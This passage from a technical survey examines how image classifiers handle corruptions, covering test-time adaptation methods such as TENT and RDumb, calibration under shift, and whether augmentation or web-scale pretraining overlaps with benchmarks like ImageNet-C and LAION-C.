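With one image per batch, TENT did no better than guessing. On mixed CIFAR-10-C batches of five or more, it was still well ahead of stored statistics, which gave an error of 50.5%. On mixed ImageNet-C batches, it did worse than an unadapted ResNet-50, which gets 82% of the images wrong at this severity, according to *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023). These figures don't isolate the effect of the statistics, because TENT also changes the weights, and that may have caused part of the damage.

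Hu and colleagues propose MixNorm, a method that doesn't depend on the batch. It keeps a slowly changing average of the statistics of all images so far and blends this with the statistics of the current image and one cropped or flipped copy. Its error on single corruptions in CIFAR-10-C was about 22% at every batch size. However, its correction is weaker when conditions are good. On ImageNet-C with one corruption and 64 images per batch, its error was 74.4%, almost 12 points higher than TENT's.

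### When the favorable conditions do hold

Some of these problems are avoidable. Statistics from a single earlier batch work nearly as well as statistics from the images being classified. An operator could therefore compute them once, from a batch with a normal mix of classes, and apply them to images that arrive singly or all belong to the same class. This works only while the corruption stays the same. If the first batch is unusual, the error persists for as long as its statistics are used.

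Nado and colleagues also argue that large batches are common. Big image-recognition services may process thousands of images per second, and they already batch them because the hardware runs more efficiently that way. Companies often install copies of one model in many places, and each copy then receives images with features particular to its location. The method would suit a camera with a dirty lens at a fixed site, for example.

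Burns and Steinhardt worry about shifts that nobody foresaw. Recomputing implicitly relies on the assumption that all images and all regions change alike. They point out that this assumption may be hard to check in practice and can do a lot of harm when it is wrong, as with the black border. The method seems reasonable for a known, steady source of corruption but risky as a general safeguard.

### Updating the weights as well

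After each batch, TENT adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. If the network gives 60% to a wrong category and 40% to the right one, this adjustment raises the wrong category's probability. TENT's changes to the weights carry over to later batches, so errors can accumulate, whereas statistics recomputed for each batch don't affect the next one.

Press and colleagues built a benchmark to test how far this goes. Each run contains 7.5 million ImageNet photographs with two corruptions applied at once. One corruption gradually becomes less severe while the other becomes more severe, as when fog turns into rain, and then a third corruption replaces the first. They chose the severities so that an unadapted ResNet-50 has about the same accuracy throughout, and made easy, medium and hard versions. The table gives average accuracy over nine runs per version.

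| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| TENT | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Recomputing only the statistics beat the unadapted network on all three versions, while TENT fell far below it. Most of the other weight-updating methods also collapsed, including some designed to prevent it. EATA was the exception. It skips images that the network is unsure about or that resemble earlier ones, and it penalizes large changes to the weights. With a vision transformer, however, even EATA fell below the unadapted network on the medium version, at 38.5% against 42.0%.

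Press and colleagues' own method, RDumb, selects images as EATA does but omits the penalty, and returns the network to its original weights after every 1,000 batches. It outperforms all the others. In their tests, accuracy peaked after about 200 batches and then declined more gradually than it had risen, so resetting the network limits the decline and sacrifices little accuracy.

A short test can't rule out a slow decline. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse when they ran TENT through 256 batches of changing CIFAR-10-C corruptions. On noise and motion blur, which each came up twice, it did as well or better the second time. The runs of Press and colleagues, however, last about 117,000 batches. The experiments also used different datasets and networks, so length may not be the only reason their results differ.

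*MixTTA* (Jung, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a vision transformer whose normalization layers treat each image separately, without batch statistics, so any failure must come from the changes to the weights. All the tests use ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Method | One corruption at a time | 15 corruptions mixed | Very uneven classes | One image per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.6% | 31.6% | 31.5% | 31.6% |
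| TENT | 51.2% | 16.2% | 52.3% | 51.0% |
| EATA | 61.7% | 56.3% | 50.1% | 47.2% |
| DeYO | 63.8% | 59.7% | 64.8% | 64.2% |
| DeYO with MixTTA | 65.6% | 62.5% | 65.6% | 66.2% |

Uneven classes and single images barely affected TENT here, though they do serious damage when a network depends on batch statistics. But mixed corruptions cut TENT's accuracy to about half that of the unadapted network, so its weight updates can fail even when bad batch statistics are not the cause. The newer methods lost only a few points on mixed corruptions. DeYO gives more weight to predictions that are consistent with an object's shape, and MixTTA adds a small correction that lets channels influence one another.

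TENT's averages also hide failures on particular corruptions. With very uneven classes, it lowered accuracy on snow from 15.9% to 10.2%, even though its average over all corruptions rose by more than 20 points.

The newer methods also helped on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. Accuracy was 18.2% without adaptation, 8.8% with TENT and 43.6% with DeYO. DeYO's gain is much larger than any that recomputed statistics have given on a natural test set. But drawings differ from photographs mainly in style, and Burns and Steinhardt would expect adjusting normalization layers to correct that kind of change, so the gain isn't evidence that these methods would help on ImageNetV2.

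### Calibration while a network adapts

Nam and colleagues found that TENT's calibration error tripled between the start and end of adaptation. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, found that TENT's predictions over the whole test were better calibrated than those of a network that never adapts. Both results can hold because TENT can begin with a large improvement from the recomputed statistics and then lose part of it.

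Kim and colleagues' results for a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-C show how accuracy and confidence contribute. The last column is the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right category. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it the most.

| Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
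| No adaptation | 18.4% | 37.4% | 19.0% | 5.49 |
| TENT | 34.2% | 40.5% | 6.4% | 3.46 |
| TENT, doubled loss | 36.6% | 43.9% | 7.3% | 3.29 |
| Reducing disagreement only | 29.8% | 30.9% | 3.7% | 3.82 |
| MIRA | 37.0% | 39.9% | 4.4% | 3.24 |

Compared with no adaptation, TENT raised accuracy by 15.8 points and confidence by 3.1, so all of its improvement in ECE came from accuracy. Doubling the strength of its loss raised accuracy by another 2.4 points but confidence by another 3.4, and ECE began to rise again. Overconfidence grows when confidence keeps increasing after gains in accuracy have slowed.

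MIRA, their own method, adds random noise to the weights of the network's last layer and checks whether each prediction changes. Predictions that change easily have less influence on the update. A variant trained only to reduce these changes had the lowest ECE in the table, but it was 4.4 points less accurate than TENT and had a worse likelihood. On ImageNetV2, too, the model with the best ECE was not the best predictor.

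TENT doesn't always produce overconfidence. On ImageNet-C's fog, Kim and colleagues found that confidence stayed above accuracy for the ResNet-34 but below it for EfficientNet-B0. A remedy that only lowers confidence would worsen EfficientNet-B0's calibration.

A changing stream of images makes it harder to choose one fixed correction. Nam and colleagues showed a non-adapting network one corruption after another. Its ECE was about 20% on both the first and the last 1,000 images, but confidence related to accuracy quite differently in the two sets, so no single temperature would have suited both. They then applied temperature scaling to networks adapting with TENT and similar methods. On CIFAR-100-C, average ECE was 13.8% when the corruption stayed the same and 44.4% when it changed, but on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C it was slightly lower with changing corruptions.

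Nam and colleagues' alternative, SICL, sets the confidence for each image separately. It makes 20 versions of the image's early features by randomly changing the mean and standard deviation of each channel, and counts how many versions get the same prediction. If 15 of the 20 agree, the initial confidence is 75%. SICL then lowers this if the prediction also stays the same after changes that destroy the image's content, since it then probably doesn't depend on what the image shows. SICL's average ECE was between 5.5% and 10.7% on the three corruption benchmarks, whether or not the corruption changed.

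SICL varies the same two statistics that corruptions disturb and recomputing corrects, so it may be particularly good at detecting unreliable predictions on corrupted images. But a dog of an unfamiliar breed in a clear photograph could get the same wrong label in all 20 versions, and SICL would then assign high confidence to a mistake.

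## When does an augmentation encode a known invariance, and when does it teach to the test?

A designer who expects blurry photographs should train the classifier on blurry photographs. But its accuracy on blurry test images is then weak evidence that it can handle unforeseen damage. Whether an augmentation is legitimate therefore depends on the claim the test result is meant to support.

### Augmentation as a statement about labels

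*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) describes augmentation as a way of "teaching invariance to the model". For example, a designer who knows that mirroring a photograph leaves its label unchanged can teach this to the network by training it on mirrored images too.

Their theory assumes more than an unchanged label. Let $X$ be an image together with its label, and let $g$ be a transformation such as mirroring. Then $X$ and $gX$ must have the same distribution:

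$$X =_d gX$$

A mirrored photograph of a cat must be as likely to turn up as the original. The transformations must also form a group, which means among other things that another transformation can undo each of them. Training then minimizes the average loss over all the transformed versions of each image:

$$\bar{L}(\theta, X) = \mathbb{E}_g\bigl[L(\theta, gX)\bigr]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.

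This averaging makes the loss less variable without changing its mean. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) splits the variance into a part between images and a part between versions of the same image. Averaging removes the part between versions. Here is an invented example with two photographs:

| Photograph | Loss, original | Loss, mirrored | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
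| B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The four separate losses and the two averages have the same mean, 0.7, but averaging reduces the variance from 0.13 to 0.09. The training set therefore gives a more reliable estimate of the true loss, which matters most when data are scarce. When Chen and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, flipping and cropping helped more when it used half the training images than when it used all of them.

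If the two distributions are only roughly equal, averaging also introduces bias, and augmentation can do harm when that bias outweighs the reduction in variance. For example, tilting a handwritten 6 slightly is harmless, but turning it upside down makes it a 9.

### Why corruptions need a further argument

Most image corruptions don't satisfy these assumptions. Noise leaves the label intact, but noisy photographs are much rarer in ImageNet than clean ones, and no transformation can fully undo a heavy blur. Chen and colleagues call training with noise "fundamentally different" from what they study, because adding noise always changes the distribution. They put mixup in the same category.

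Their result on variance therefore doesn't justify training on corruptions. The designer needs two other premises: that the label survives the corruption, and that the corruption will be common enough in use to be worth the cost. In the experiments of Yin and colleagues, training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on shot noise by 24.6 points but lowered it on clean images by 2.6. If a share $q$ of the images in use has shot noise and the rest are clean, the training pays off when

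$$24.6\,q > 2.6\,(1-q)$$

that is, when more than about one image in ten is noisy. An engineer who knows the camera can often make such a forecast, and training on the expected noise is then ordinary good practice.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a similar forecast into their definition of corruption robustness. For a classifier $f$ and a set of corruptions $C$, it is the average accuracy

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\bigl[P(f(c(x)) = y)\bigr]$$

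where the probability of each corruption $c$ is meant to approximate how often it occurs in the real world. Two people can use this formula with very different sets $C$.

### One classifier, two claims

Suppose a factory camera photographs parts on a conveyor belt that moves at 0.5 metres per second. The shutter stays open for 4 milliseconds, so each part moves 2 millimetres during the exposure. At 5 pixels per millimetre, this gives a blur 10 pixels long, always in the same direction. For this camera, $C$ contains little besides that blur. An engineer who applies it to the training images is encoding a fact about the equipment, and the test images should have exactly the same blur. The engineer still has to test on new photographs, preferably from the production line, because simulated blur may differ from the camera's.

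Suppose the manufacturer advertises the same classifier as robust to any degradation and cites its score on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. The set $C$ is now enormous, and the 15 corruptions are only a sample from it. The average score on that sample is a fair estimate of the average over $C$ only if nobody used the sample to build the classifier.

An invented example shows how wrong the estimate can be. It assumes 100 equally common kinds of degradation, including the benchmark's 15. Accuracy is 85% on each kind covered in training and 60% on every other kind.

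| Kinds covered in training | Accuracy on the benchmark | Accuracy on all 100 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| The benchmark's four blurs | 66.7% | 61.0% |
| The benchmark's 15 corruptions | 85.0% | 63.8% |
| 90 kinds, including the benchmark's 15 | 85.0% | 82.5% |

The classifiers in the last two rows have the same benchmark score, but only one is broadly robust. When training and test overlap, the benchmark therefore can't support a claim of general robustness. The claim may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

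Even an uncontaminated average wouldn't show that a model is robust to every kind of degradation, because it can be high even if the model fails completely on one kind. Mintun and colleagues give the example of a driving system that does well on the usual corruption benchmarks but fails in glare.

### Three ways a benchmark can shape a model

The most obvious way to teach to the test is to train on a test operation. The benchmark's rule discourages this but permits it if researchers disclose it. It is also easy to do by accident. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) found that the ordinary training of the standard pretrained networks they used had already included random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. Brightness and contrast are among the 15 test corruptions. Such overlap can raise the baseline's score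 as well as a new method's, and so make the new method's gain look smaller. Mintun and colleagues avoided this by leaving color changes out of the default augmentation for the ImageNet networks they trained.

Researchers can also train on an operation that resembles a test corruption. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image can imitate motion blur. Removing operations by name, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for AugMix, doesn't prevent this. Detecting the resemblance requires a measure of similarity, such as minimal sample distance (MSD).

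Finally, researchers can teach to the test by using the benchmark score to choose a method or its settings, even if no training image looks like a test corruption. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that are equally robust over all possible corruptions, but whose scores on the benchmark's 15 corruptions vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will on average score about 1.9 points above its true robustness. Testing on new photographs with the same corruptions wouldn't reveal the error, because the advantage comes from the corruptions. The same thing can happen across a whole field if researchers adopt and build on the methods that raise the ImageNet-C score.

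Siedel and colleagues' work on repainted synthetic images shows how hard it is to rule out tuning to the benchmark. They set aside a fifth of the training images and chose their settings by the average of clean accuracy and corruption robustness on them. This keeps the test photographs out of the tuning. But they don't specify which corruptions they applied to the held-out images, so the settings may still suit the standard 15 especially well. Their results on C-bar are a useful check, and the method kept more than half of its gain there.

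They also found a subtler leak. The network that generated their synthetic images had been trained on the full training set, including the photographs they had set aside for validation. The synthetic images therefore resembled the validation images, which inflated validation accuracy and led them to overestimate the best proportion of synthetic images.

### Holding out corruptions as well as photographs

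If the augmentations are a training set and the corruptions a test set, as Mintun and colleagues suggest, ordinary practice would also require a validation set of corruptions that researchers could consult as often as they like while choosing settings. They would use the test corruptions only at the end. Both sets of corruptions can be applied to the same ImageNet validation photographs, because only the types of corruption need to differ.

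In ordinary image classification, researchers have sometimes managed without such a split because the datasets are so large. Mintun and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to corruption benchmarks, because the sets of augmentations and corruptions are so small.

The validation corruptions must also differ from the test corruptions. If both sets contain noise, a setting that happens to suit noise will do well on both. This is why Mintun and colleagues considered the four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C unsuitable. Speckle noise, which grows stronger where the image is brighter, closely resembles the three noises in the main set. Gaussian blur, like defocus blur, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. Spatter and saturation have less obvious counterparts, although frost, like spatter, covers parts of the picture.

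Laugros and colleagues sorted 40 corruptions into six categories and found that robustness in one category was a poor predictor of robustness in another. Researchers could therefore split the corruptions by category, tuning on some categories and testing on the others. They should repeat this with different categories held out, because the result of a single split would depend too much on which categories were in the test.

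A stricter version would choose test corruptions for each model that are unlike that model's own augmentations. Mintun and colleagues suggest something close to this for checking a system before deployment. Two models would then face different tests, so their scores would no longer be comparable. That matters for a leaderboard but much less for a buyer assessing one product.

### Recalibrating on a simulated corruption

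The same questions arise when researchers use corruptions only to correct a network's confidence. Salvador and colleagues left the network's weights unchanged. They set aside 5,000 labelled photographs, pixelated them at each of the benchmark's five severities, and fitted a separate temperature to each of the six resulting calibration sets, including the originals.

At test time, their method computes the network's average confidence on the unlabelled test images and uses the temperature from the calibration set with the closest average. If the six sets average 80%, 74%, 70%, 65%, 56% and 47%, and the test images average 66%, it uses the temperature from the 65% set. About 100 test images were enough to choose well. A simpler version fits one temperature to all six sets together.

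Salvador and colleagues removed pixelation, brightness, contrast and saturation from the test because the networks had trained on them, which left 12 of the 16 corruptions. Both versions had a lower average ECE than the other methods in the comparison, and the advantage was largest at high severities.

Leaving pixelation out of the test keeps training from directly reusing a test operation, but pixelation might still resemble some of the 12 test corruptions. To check this, they repeated the experiment with other corruptions in place of pixelation, each time leaving the chosen one out of the test. The choice made little difference on CIFAR-10 but mattered more on ImageNet, especially at high severities. So similarity to the test corruptions doesn't seem to explain the CIFAR-10 result, though averaging over all of them could hide an advantage on the most similar ones.

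A less visible connection to the benchmark is that the calibration images covered the same five severity levels as the test images, so they were probably damaged to a similar extent. This matters most for the single temperature, which is a compromise across that mix of levels. It did worse than the matched temperatures on mildly corrupted images, and a user whose images are mostly mildly corrupted would have the same problem.

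Tests without simulated corruptions are therefore more informative. The table shows ECE on the version of ImageNetV2 closest to the original test set, on black-and-white sketches, and on Office-Home, where networks trained on one style of picture, such as clip art, classify pictures in another.

| Calibration | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.77% | 22.29% | 13.95% |
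| Temperature from clean images | 4.81% | 16.09% | 13.89% |
| One temperature, clean and pixelated images | 4.71% | 15.86% | 12.47% |
| Matched temperature | 4.44% | 10.71% | 14.32% |

Ordinary temperature scaling produced nearly all of the improvement on ImageNetV2. On sketches, the matched temperature cut ECE by another third, although a sketch looks nothing like a pixelated photograph. The relationship between average confidence and the temperature a network needs carried over, and it doesn't depend on the images looking alike.

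But the method works only if the relationship holds for the new images, and on Office-Home the matched temperature was slightly worse than no calibration. The method should also fail on images that look normal, such as the new subtypes that Su and colleagues tested. Confidence falls too little on these images, so the method would match them to a calibration set that was too easy and leave the network overconfident. The evidence supports using it for visible damage, but not for every change in the data.

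### An adapter trained on all 15 corruptions

Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, come close to teaching invariance directly. They add small trainable parts, called adapters, to a network whose own weights stay fixed. In the version that uses clean images, the main part of the training loss is

$$\sum_{l} \bigl\|h_l^{\theta}(c(x)) - h_l(x)\bigr\|^2$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the original network's average feature vector after layer $l$ for a clean image $x$, and $h_l^{\theta}(c(x))$ is the adapted network's vector for a corrupted copy. The loss is small when the corrupted copy produces nearly the same features as the clean image at every layer.

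For their main results, Sabour and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of the 15 corruptions, using only the other 14. This keeps the tested corruption out of training but leaves similar corruptions in. For example, the adapter tested on Gaussian noise was trained on shot noise and impulse noise.

They also trained a single adapter on all 15 corruptions and tested it on the four extra ones, which they call a strict setting. *BIRD* (2025) used almost the same division, training "teacher" networks on the standard corruptions and testing their "students" on the four extra ones. The table shows the accuracy that Sabour and colleagues report for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 images at the highest severity. PEA, an earlier method, adjusts a network's features to the test images without training on corruptions.

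| Test corruption | No adaptation | PEA | Adapter | Adapter's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 38.8% | 64.3% | 80.7% | 41.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 70.6% | 80.9% | 84.4% | 13.8 |
| Spatter | 85.3% | 87.3% | 86.4% | 1.1 |
| Saturation | 80.7% | 85.5% | 81.8% | 1.1 |

The adapter had the best average, 83.4% against 79.5% for PEA. But about 96% of the adapter's total gain came from speckle noise and Gaussian blur, the two corruptions that closely resemble ones used in training. The unadapted network already did well on spatter and saturation, which left less room to improve, but this can't fully explain the difference, because PEA gained 4.8 points on saturation and the adapter only 1.1. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, where the adapter beat PEA on speckle noise and blur but did worse on spatter and saturation.

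The results for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, are more encouraging. On ImageNet, the adapter raised its accuracy on spatter from 38.3% to 45.7%, a larger gain than the 6.1 points on Gaussian blur. Accuracy on saturation barely changed. Sabour and colleagues conclude that the correction transfers to unseen corruptions. That seems right for noise and blur, and possible for spatter. But four corruptions, two of which closely resemble seen ones, are weak evidence for a claim about unseen corruptions in general.

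On the four extra corruptions, they report only accuracy. They measured calibration with the separate adapters. With the vision transformer on ImageNet-C, the adapter's ECE was 17.8%, or 13.0% when they adjusted the strength of the correction to each test batch. Both are much lower than PEA's 33.4% but higher than the unadapted network's 11.5%. On CIFAR-100-C, the adapter lowered ECE from the unadapted network's 10.1% to 8.5%, or 8.1% with the adjustment.

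### What a robustness claim should disclose

*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) is a good model for reporting overlap. It tests a classifier on images with changed zoom and brightness, and its full training recipe includes both changes over the same ranges as the test. The researchers therefore trained a second version without the zoom changes or any adjustments to brightness, contrast and tone, and based their conclusions about robustness on it. They also note that this version was still trained with blur and noise, which may contribute to its robustness. The full recipe did better on clean images, and a factory that expects changes in zoom and brightness would have good reason to use it.

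Mintun and colleagues suggest asking whether a system's augmentations resemble the test corruptions, whether its validation corruptions are broad enough, and whether it still does well on a new, dissimilar set. Together with the cases above, their questions suggest that a paper or product claiming general robustness should report:

- the damage it claims to cover, with severities, and whether the designers expect that damage in use or are using it to represent damage they can't foresee;
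- every operation in training, with its range, including default augmentation, pretraining and any images used to fit a temperature;
- results with and without the operations that match or resemble a test corruption;
- which corruptions guided the choice of method and settings, and how many settings the researchers tried;
- results for each corruption separately, so that a large gain on noise can't hide a small one elsewhere;
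- results on corruptions that are unlike both the training augmentations and the validation corruptions;
- for calibration, accuracy and the Brier score alongside ECE, compared with the unmodified network as well as with rival methods.

The factory camera's buyer needs to know much less, only the range of belt speeds and exposure times that the training covered and how the classifier performs on new photographs from the line.

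## Does the overlap problem return with models trained on web images?

AugMix could leave blur out of training by deleting it from a list of operations. But many current image models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of images collected from the web with little filtering, and some of these are already out of focus, grainy or heavily compressed. Overlap with a corruption benchmark then comes from the data itself, so excluding an operation can't remove it.

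A training set this large can contain many damaged images even if damage is rare. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web images with captions. If 1% of them were noticeably blurred, it would contain 4 million blurred images, more than three times the size of ImageNet's training set. Mintun and colleagues found that a network can learn to handle noise from a very small share of noisy images, so 1% could be more than enough for a model to learn to handle blur.

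ImageNet's photographs also come from the web, but people checked and selected them, so they differ from other web images only in degree. Hendrycks and Dietterich expected progress on ImageNet-C to indicate general robustness because its corruptions are "diverse and numerous". That inference is weaker if most of those corruptions appeared in a model's training data.

### Early signs in 2020

The first hints came from experiments with test-time batch normalization, which recomputes a network's normalization statistics on the corrupted images. Schneider and colleagues tried it on ResNeXt-101 networks with and without pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The scores are mean corruption errors on ImageNet-C, so lower is better.

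| Network | Pretraining | Stored statistics | Recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | none (ImageNet only) | 66.6% | 56.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | Instagram | 51.7% | 51.6% |
| Larger ResNeXt-101 | Instagram | 45.7% | 47.3% |

Recomputing the statistics gained 9.9 points for the network trained without the Instagram images but almost nothing for the one trained with them, and it made the larger network slightly worse. Nado and colleagues found that recomputing also hurt a Noisy Student network, which had additionally trained on 300 million images from JFT, a Google dataset. They suggested that JFT probably contains many images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions, so the stored statistics already suited them.

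This explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it. JFT is private, so outsiders can't check it for corrupted images. Noisy Student also uses augmentation, which could have had a similar effect. The Instagram networks were later trained on ImageNet, which would normally update their stored statistics, so the benefit probably comes from their weights. A network that had learned to tolerate corruption more generally would also have gained little from new statistics.

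### The evidence that web data contain the test corruptions

Li, Klein and colleagues argue in *LAION-C*, which introduces a replacement for ImageNet-C, that the overlap problem does return with models trained on web images. They searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. The search does not establish how common such images are.

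They also measured how far each benchmark is from LAION as a whole, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of two sets of image features:

$$FID = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

The FID from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new benchmark, so the new images are less typical of the web than ImageNet-C's. But FID, like the MMD measure that Mintun and colleagues rejected, can miss a small share of similar images, so LAION may still contain some images like the new ones.

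Li and colleagues' last argument relies on difficulty, which they treat as a rough sign that a distortion is unfamiliar to a model. On versions of the two benchmarks with the same 16 categories, strong models all scored about equally well on ImageNet-C but differed widely on LAION-C. This seems the weakest of their three arguments, because a distortion that hides most of an object makes the object hard to recognize even if the model has often seen that distortion.

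### Six distortions that are rare on the web

The new benchmark uses deliberately artificial distortions:

| Distortion | Effect on the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with another picture of similar average color |
| Vertical lines | redraws the image in short, bent vertical strokes |
| Glitched | moves regions sideways and separates the color channels |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid |
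| Geometric shapes | covers the image with squares, circles and stars |
| Stickers | pastes on small patches of other photographs |

Each distortion has five intensity levels. At the highest, shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object. The benchmark applies every distortion at every level to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, which gives about 131,000 images.

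Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and two chatbot models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose a category, and they earned small bonuses for accuracy. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels; guessing would score about 6%.

| Observer | Mosaic | Lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
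|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| EVA-02-L | 53.6% | 58.2% | 78.2% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 66.8% |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | 45.2% | 51.2% | 69.8% | 88.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% | 84.4% | 60.9% | 38.1% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 19.9% |
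| Best person | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Average person | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 47.0% |

These scores are from 2025, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so current models may do considerably better. The best models already beat the best person on average. Their lead came from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions, the best person and the best model scored within about five points of each other.

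The models don't seem to succeed the way people do. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use scraps of background still visible between the stickers. Models and people also made quite different mistakes. Their agreement reached at most about 0.45 on a scale where 1 means errors on exactly the same images and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

To check that the distorted images were still recognizable, the researchers trained the ViT-H further on about 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57.2% to 87.7%, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The increase also shows how much exposure to distortions can raise a score. If web images gave a model comparable exposure to blur and compression, that exposure could account for much of a high ImageNet-C score. For the same reason, LAION-C will stop working as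 a test of unfamiliar damage if developers start training on it.

### Does broad exposure produce general robustness?

One reply is that exposure is a legitimate source of robustness, as training on the expected blur was for the factory camera. A training set that covers enough kinds of damage could also teach a network to handle kinds it doesn't cover.

The LAION-C results give this some support. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means about 83% of model pairs were in the same order on both. If ImageNet-C scores reflected only exposure to its 15 corruptions, they shouldn't predict performance on LAION-C's glitches and mosaics so well. But larger and more accurate models may do better on both benchmarks for reasons unrelated to exposure.

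Two networks of similar size and nearly equal clean accuracy allow a closer comparison. Both are ViT-B vision transformers:

| Pretraining | Clean ImageNet accuracy | LAION-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, web images with captions | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| ImageNet-21k, about 14 million photographs | 85.5% | 47.1% |

The network pretrained on far fewer images did better by more than ten points. It also uses smaller image patches and was trained with a recipe built around augmentation and regularization, so the comparison doesn't show that web images are harmful, but it does suggest that the amount of web data isn't what matters most here. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that corruption robustness doesn't necessarily increase with the size of the model or its training set.

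The training task may also create overlap. EVA learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may help models handle stickers and shapes. Results for BEiT-v2, which also learned this way, only partly support that suggestion. Its large version scored 43.8% on stickers, well above most models, but 11.8% on shapes, below even ResNet-50.

### Removing similar images from the training set

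A better way to separate exposure from generalization is to remove the suspect images and retrain. Researchers have done this for drawings and paintings with CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. CLIP can classify a photograph "zero-shot", without training on labeled examples of the task, by choosing the category whose caption fits best. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on natural shifts.

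In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether close matches in the training data explained such results. They started with about 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch. For example, if the closest ImageNet image had a similarity of 0.6 to a sketch of a dog, they removed any LAION image above 0.6. The remaining data were no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

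Removing the near-matches took 8.3 million images out of CLIP's training data, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary model trained on ImageNet with the same clean accuracy would get about 14%. Near-matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

This filtering has a weakness, because removing close matches for a sketched dog leaves sketches of many other things in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's most heavily filtered set were still drawings, paintings or other renditions. They labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate natural images from renditions. With a threshold strict enough for 98% precision, the classifiers identified 57 million natural images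 and 16 million renditions. The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of about 57 million images and tested it on cleaned-up test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy, natural | Accuracy, renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP kept less than half of its accuracy on them and lost none on natural images. The ratio of its accuracy on renditions to that of a model trained on a random sample stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so the result probably isn't specific to one size. This is strong evidence that much of CLIP's success with renditions comes from exposure to the style, though not necessarily to near-copies of the test images.

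### What a similar test for corruptions would need

No comparable study seems to exist for blur, noise or compression. The same design could work. Researchers would label a sample of web images by the damage they contain, train a classifier to find, say, blurred images, and remove them. They would then train one model on the filtered set and another on a random set of the same size. The useful quantity is

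$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{accuracy on blur, trained on filtered images}}{\text{accuracy on blur, trained on random images}}$$

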